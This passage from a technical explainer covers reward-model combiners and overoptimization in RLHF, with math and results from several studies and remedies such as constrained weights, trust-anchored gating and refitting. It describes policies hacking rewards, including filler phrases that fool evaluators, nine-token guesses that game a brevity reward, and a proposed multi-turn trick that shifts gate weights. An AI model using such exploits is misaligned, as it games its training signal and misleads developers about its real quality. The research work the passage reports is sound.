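The combiner with the worst weights assigns the highest reward, but its true gain from 16 responses is 1.25, about what the correct weights would achieve with six. The constrained weights achieve a gain equivalent to that of the correct weights with 11 responses.

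These figures assume that head B absorbs half of the label noise. When both heads also make their own errors, the best-of-16 gain falls only from 1.66 to 1.64 at the leverage estimated for ArmoRM's HelpSteer heads, and from 1.65 to 1.56 at the higher leverage of the Argilla-Capybara head.

The same approach works for training a policy. If training finds the policy with the highest average reward for a given KL divergence, the gain in quality in this normal model is

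$$\rho\sqrt{2K}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and quality. It is 1 for the correct weights, 0.89 for the constrained ones and 0.71 for the unconstrained ones. To gain 2 points of quality, the policy has to move 2, 2.5 or 4 nats from its starting point, respectively. Moving further also gives the policy more opportunity to reach responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

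None of these weights makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a reward that equals quality plus independent normal noise. On average, each extra point of reward comes with

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. That is 0.8 for the constrained weights and 0.5 for the unconstrained ones, and it is never negative. Since gold rewards did fall in their experiments, they concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism must be at work.

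Rare, large errors are enough to cause a reversal. Suppose that 1% of responses contain a phrase that lifts their reward above every ordinary response, although their quality is only average. Even with the correct combiner weights, the quality gain is 1.50 for best-of-16, 0.92 for best-of-100 and almost zero for best-of-1,000, because a sample that large nearly always contains the phrase. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, since each reward for the phrase makes the policy more likely to write it again.

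### How a policy could exploit wrong weights

The simplest route is through too much weight on one head. A head's influence on the policy depends on its weight and on how much its scores vary between responses to the same prompt. If the heads are uncorrelated and head $k$ has standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its correlation with the total reward is

$$\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}$$

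If two uncorrelated heads have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the combined reward are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second head.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the consequences in *MO-GRPO* by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. Training raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time. In one case the policy replied in simple English, which scored 0.99 on the Japanese readability measure.

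The dominance in this experiment came from unequal variances, so the experiment shows the effect of excess influence but not that leakage produces enough influence to have that effect. Ichihara and colleagues fixed the problem by standardizing each reward separately before adding them, which raised the preference rate to 68.8%. That fix doesn't suit a learned combiner because dividing $w_k s_k$ by its own standard deviation cancels any positive $w_k$, discarding correct weights along with overfitted ones.

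Negative weights can also reward a policy for making a response worse. If head A measures quality perfectly but has a weight of −1, and head B has a weight of 2, then lowering head A's score by 1 without changing head B's makes the response one point worse and raises its reward by 1. To find such responses, the policy has to learn which drops in quality leave head B's score unchanged. If head B had all the weight, the same change would earn nothing.

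Desirable attributes sometimes receive negative weights. When Go and colleagues fitted their 14 weights to scores from Flan-T5, a small open model from Google, readability received −0.120 and relevance −0.056. With scores from GPT-3.5, both weights were positive. The scores came from prompted models, so leakage can't explain the negative weights, which may instead reflect overlap between the features. They also report that readability rose during best-of-n sampling, though by less than detail and attention to context. Most of their features are positively correlated, so selecting detailed responses tends to select readable ones too. The claim that a policy would learn to lower a negatively weighted attribute is therefore an inference, more plausible for reinforcement learning than for sampling from a fixed policy.

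A gate's weights could shift with the wording of the prompt. If a gate has memorized that it should favour verbosity on one training prompt, it may do the same on other prompts with similar wording, and the policy will then learn to write long answers to them. The developer normally supplies the prompts, so the policy can't choose the gate's weights. In a conversation with several turns, however, the policy's earlier responses become part of the prompt that the gate reads. A policy could then learn to write something in its first reply that shifts the weights and raises the score of its second. This is also an inference, which the experiments discussed here don't directly demonstrate.

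The closest evidence on gates is mixed. In Fu and Xue's reward models, a router chose experts for each token, including tokens in the response, so the policy could influence its choices. Fu and Xue expected a policy to exploit this, so they merged the experts into one model. With four active experts, training against the merged model reached a high gold reward earlier than training with the router, and the reward stayed fairly stable. With six, gold reward fell after its peak with the merged model but generally kept rising with the router.

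### Composite rewards with hand-set weights

Even well-chosen weights can become wrong as the policy changes. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other measures of wording and diversity.

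When PPO maximized either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value where quality peaked a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points found separately. They attribute this difference to correlation between the rewards. A developer who tests each head alone can therefore stop training the policy at the wrong point when the heads are combined.

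One remedy changes the weights during training. The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward to its proxy point, the score beyond which it is no longer informative. A reward's weight rises while the reward is below this target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, which is useful here because it pulls back a score that has passed the target. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

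For comparison, the researchers chose the best fixed weights from ten trial runs of 128,000 steps. When they trained three times as long, the fixed-weight policy was less stable than the constrained one, so the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts. A combiner fitted once to preference pairs has the same limitation, even if it is fitted on out-of-fold scores, because those pairs contain responses from before the policy was trained.

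The experiment is small, with two rewards and one kind of task, and the weights were not fitted to preference labels. The remedy also needs some measurements of true quality to locate the proxy points.

### A fitted combiner without leakage

Go and colleagues tested whether their 14-weight combiner resists optimization better than an ordinary reward model, which they built by fine-tuning all 3 billion parameters of Flan-T5. They used 20,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, and took the gold reward from existing preference models.

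The rank correlations in the table measure how closely the average gold score followed the average reward as $n$ increased. In a separate test with the datasets' own preference labels, Claude 2 compared responses chosen by best-of-16 with randomly chosen ones.

| Reward | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights on GPT-3.5 scores | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
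| 14 weights on Flan-T5 scores | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5 versions, since the GPT-3.5 version was tested only up to $n = 16$ and the others up to 256. On SHP, the fine-tuned model's reward had almost no relationship with the gold score as $n$ grew, while the 14-weight combiner's reward still tracked it closely. The difference in win rates is within the margin of error on SHP but not on HH-RLHF.

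Because the combiner had few weights, its scores depended little on which examples it was trained on. Two combiners fitted to separate halves of the data gave similar scores, even to responses selected by best-of-256, and about 500 examples were enough to achieve this. Two fine-tuned reward models disagreed much more.

Most of the improvement came from the prompted scores. On HH-RLHF, Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone had a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 58.8% for the fine-tuned model. Adding the other 13 features raised it to 74.2%, a gain of about one standard error. The experiment supports using scores that weren't trained on the labels, but provides little evidence of how much the weights matter.

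### Averages and ensembles

A plain average has no fitted weights, so it can't have an overfitted combiner. A policy can still exploit it if the scorers share errors. If $J$ scorers each have error variance $v$ and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average has error variance

$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\right)$$

With $r = 0.5$, four scorers reduce the variance to $0.625v$, and no number of scorers can reduce it below $0.5v$.

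Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, showed how a policy can exploit such shared errors. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

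Averaging the judgements of four models from different developers made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy found empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers for 1%.

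Other ensemble results are more favourable, but the benefit depends on the models and how their scores are combined. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in the gold-reward setup of Gao and colleagues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the gains from simple averaging in that study as limited, and found no significant gain from it in its own experiments with 70-million-parameter reward models. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum of several rewards did much better. The minimum is cautious because a response scores high only if every model rates it highly, but it still fails if they all make the same mistake.

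### Hacking with rewards that are individually sound

A combination of rewards can also fail when each reward accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved this for a simple case and observed it in language models. Their theory has a primary reward $R_P$, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three actions, and one of them never earns either reward. The other two are:

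| Action | Chance of earning $R_P$ | Chance of earning $R_A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the auxiliary reward | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Favour the primary reward | $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ | $\eta$ |

Here $\eta$ measures how compatible the rewards are and $\rho$ measures how often an attempt at the primary task succeeds. The combiner $f$ is symmetric, which means that swapping the two rewards doesn't change the result. The auxiliary action then has an advantage of

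$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

With a simple sum, the auxiliary action earns more than the primary action whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, because the policy can be certain of being brief but not of being correct. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the auxiliary action earns 1.10 on average and the primary action 1.01. If people value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the auxiliary action's true value is 0.19 and the primary action's is 0.83.

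Li and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the auxiliary action from any starting point under the average updates of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group. The theorem holds for every symmetric combiner that gives a higher reward for one success than for none and never lowers the reward when another success is added.

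They then trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was given for responses under 200 tokens, which a developer might reasonably want, and the other for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grader. The table gives the share of test problems that the policy solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
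|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Each reward standardized separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Constraint based on Moskovitz and colleagues | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
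| Trust-anchored gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing responses of about nine tokens that contained only a guess and no attempt at a solution, even though short correct solutions existed. The separate standardization that had helped with translation failed here, as did the constrained method. In programming, where the auxiliary reward favored fast programs, equal weights cut the 4B model's success rate from 0.593 to 0.350.

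A fitted combiner usually isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The row with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is more relevant. It shows that a strong preference for correctness can still fail, and GRPO's standardization explains why. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and one is brief. The brief response earns $w_A$ and the others earn 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the brief response

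$$\frac{w_A - w_A/8}{w_A\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so training pushes the policy toward brevity as strongly at a weight of 0.1 as at 0.5. Out-of-fold scores can't help with this, because the weight cancels after the combiner has applied it. Some versions of GRPO omit the division. Equal weights also failed with one of those versions, but the main comparison didn't test that version with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

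Trust-anchored gating (TAG), the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one:

$$R_{\mathrm{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an incorrect response earns 0 whether or not it is brief, a long correct response earns 0.5, and a brief correct response earns 1. Under this reward, the policy in the theoretical model converges to the primary action from any starting point. In the brevity experiment, the 4B model's responses were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and its success rate fell from 0.634 to 0.581. When the reward required both correctness and brevity, the success rate was much lower, at 0.219, because a long correct response then earned nothing.

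A small neural network over the head scores could learn a similar condition from preferences, but only if the training pairs include responses that are very poor on one attribute.

TAG assumes that one reward deserves priority. To find it, Li and colleagues train a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward that moves its policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the policy into unusual behaviour. The correctness reward moved its policy least in every setting, and the auxiliary rewards moved theirs 2.8 to 23 times as far. This selection requires at least one reward without an easy shortcut, and Li and colleagues warn that moving the policy only a little doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

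Applying TAG to a reward model would require further assumptions. Its theory covers two binary rewards, whereas heads give graded and noisy scores. If the developer chose an overfitted head as the anchor, its errors would affect all the credit given to the other heads. The experiments also used automatic correctness checks, which are far more reliable than most learned heads.

### Refitting the combiner on the policy's new responses

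Refitting the combiner on newly labelled responses from the trained policy addresses both the leak and the change in the policy. The heads have never trained on these responses, so their scores don't reflect noise in the new labels. The new labels also show which heads have become unreliable.

In the two-head example where both heads make errors, the out-of-fold weights were 0.57 on head A and 0.29 on head B. Suppose the policy learns to write responses that confuse head B, raising that head's error variance from 0.5 to 2. If quality still has variance 1, refitting the combiner on fresh labels gives weights of 0.73 and 0.09. The developer doesn't have to retrain the heads, and needs relatively few labels because the combiner has only two parameters. But if a new trick fools both heads equally, no choice of weights will correct it, and the developer has to retrain the heads or add a new one.

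Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of retraining a whole reward model on fresh data. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers retrained the reward model on these labels, then trained the policy with PPO. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

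Training on the pairs from all rounds worked better than using only the latest pairs or a sample of fixed size. But the heads may have trained on the older pairs, so a developer training a combiner needs out-of-fold scores for those pairs before adding them to the new ones. If the heads also retrain on the new labels, the new pairs need out-of-fold scores too, or the leak returns.

The policy should also restart from the original model after each refit. Wolf and colleagues found this most reliable, because policies that had over-optimized often failed to recover even with a better reward model. The drawback is that each round discards the previous round's policy training.

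*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training the reward model to give low scores to responses that the policy finds by sampling and selection, while still predicting the original preference labels accurately. Lower scores reduce the reward the policy gains from exploiting the model where it has little data, but they can also penalize good responses that are new. Fresh labels can distinguish these good responses from exploits.

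Refitting has diminishing returns. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, improvements slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The average reward and average gold score got closer with each round, but their distributions still diverged once the policy had moved far from its starting point.
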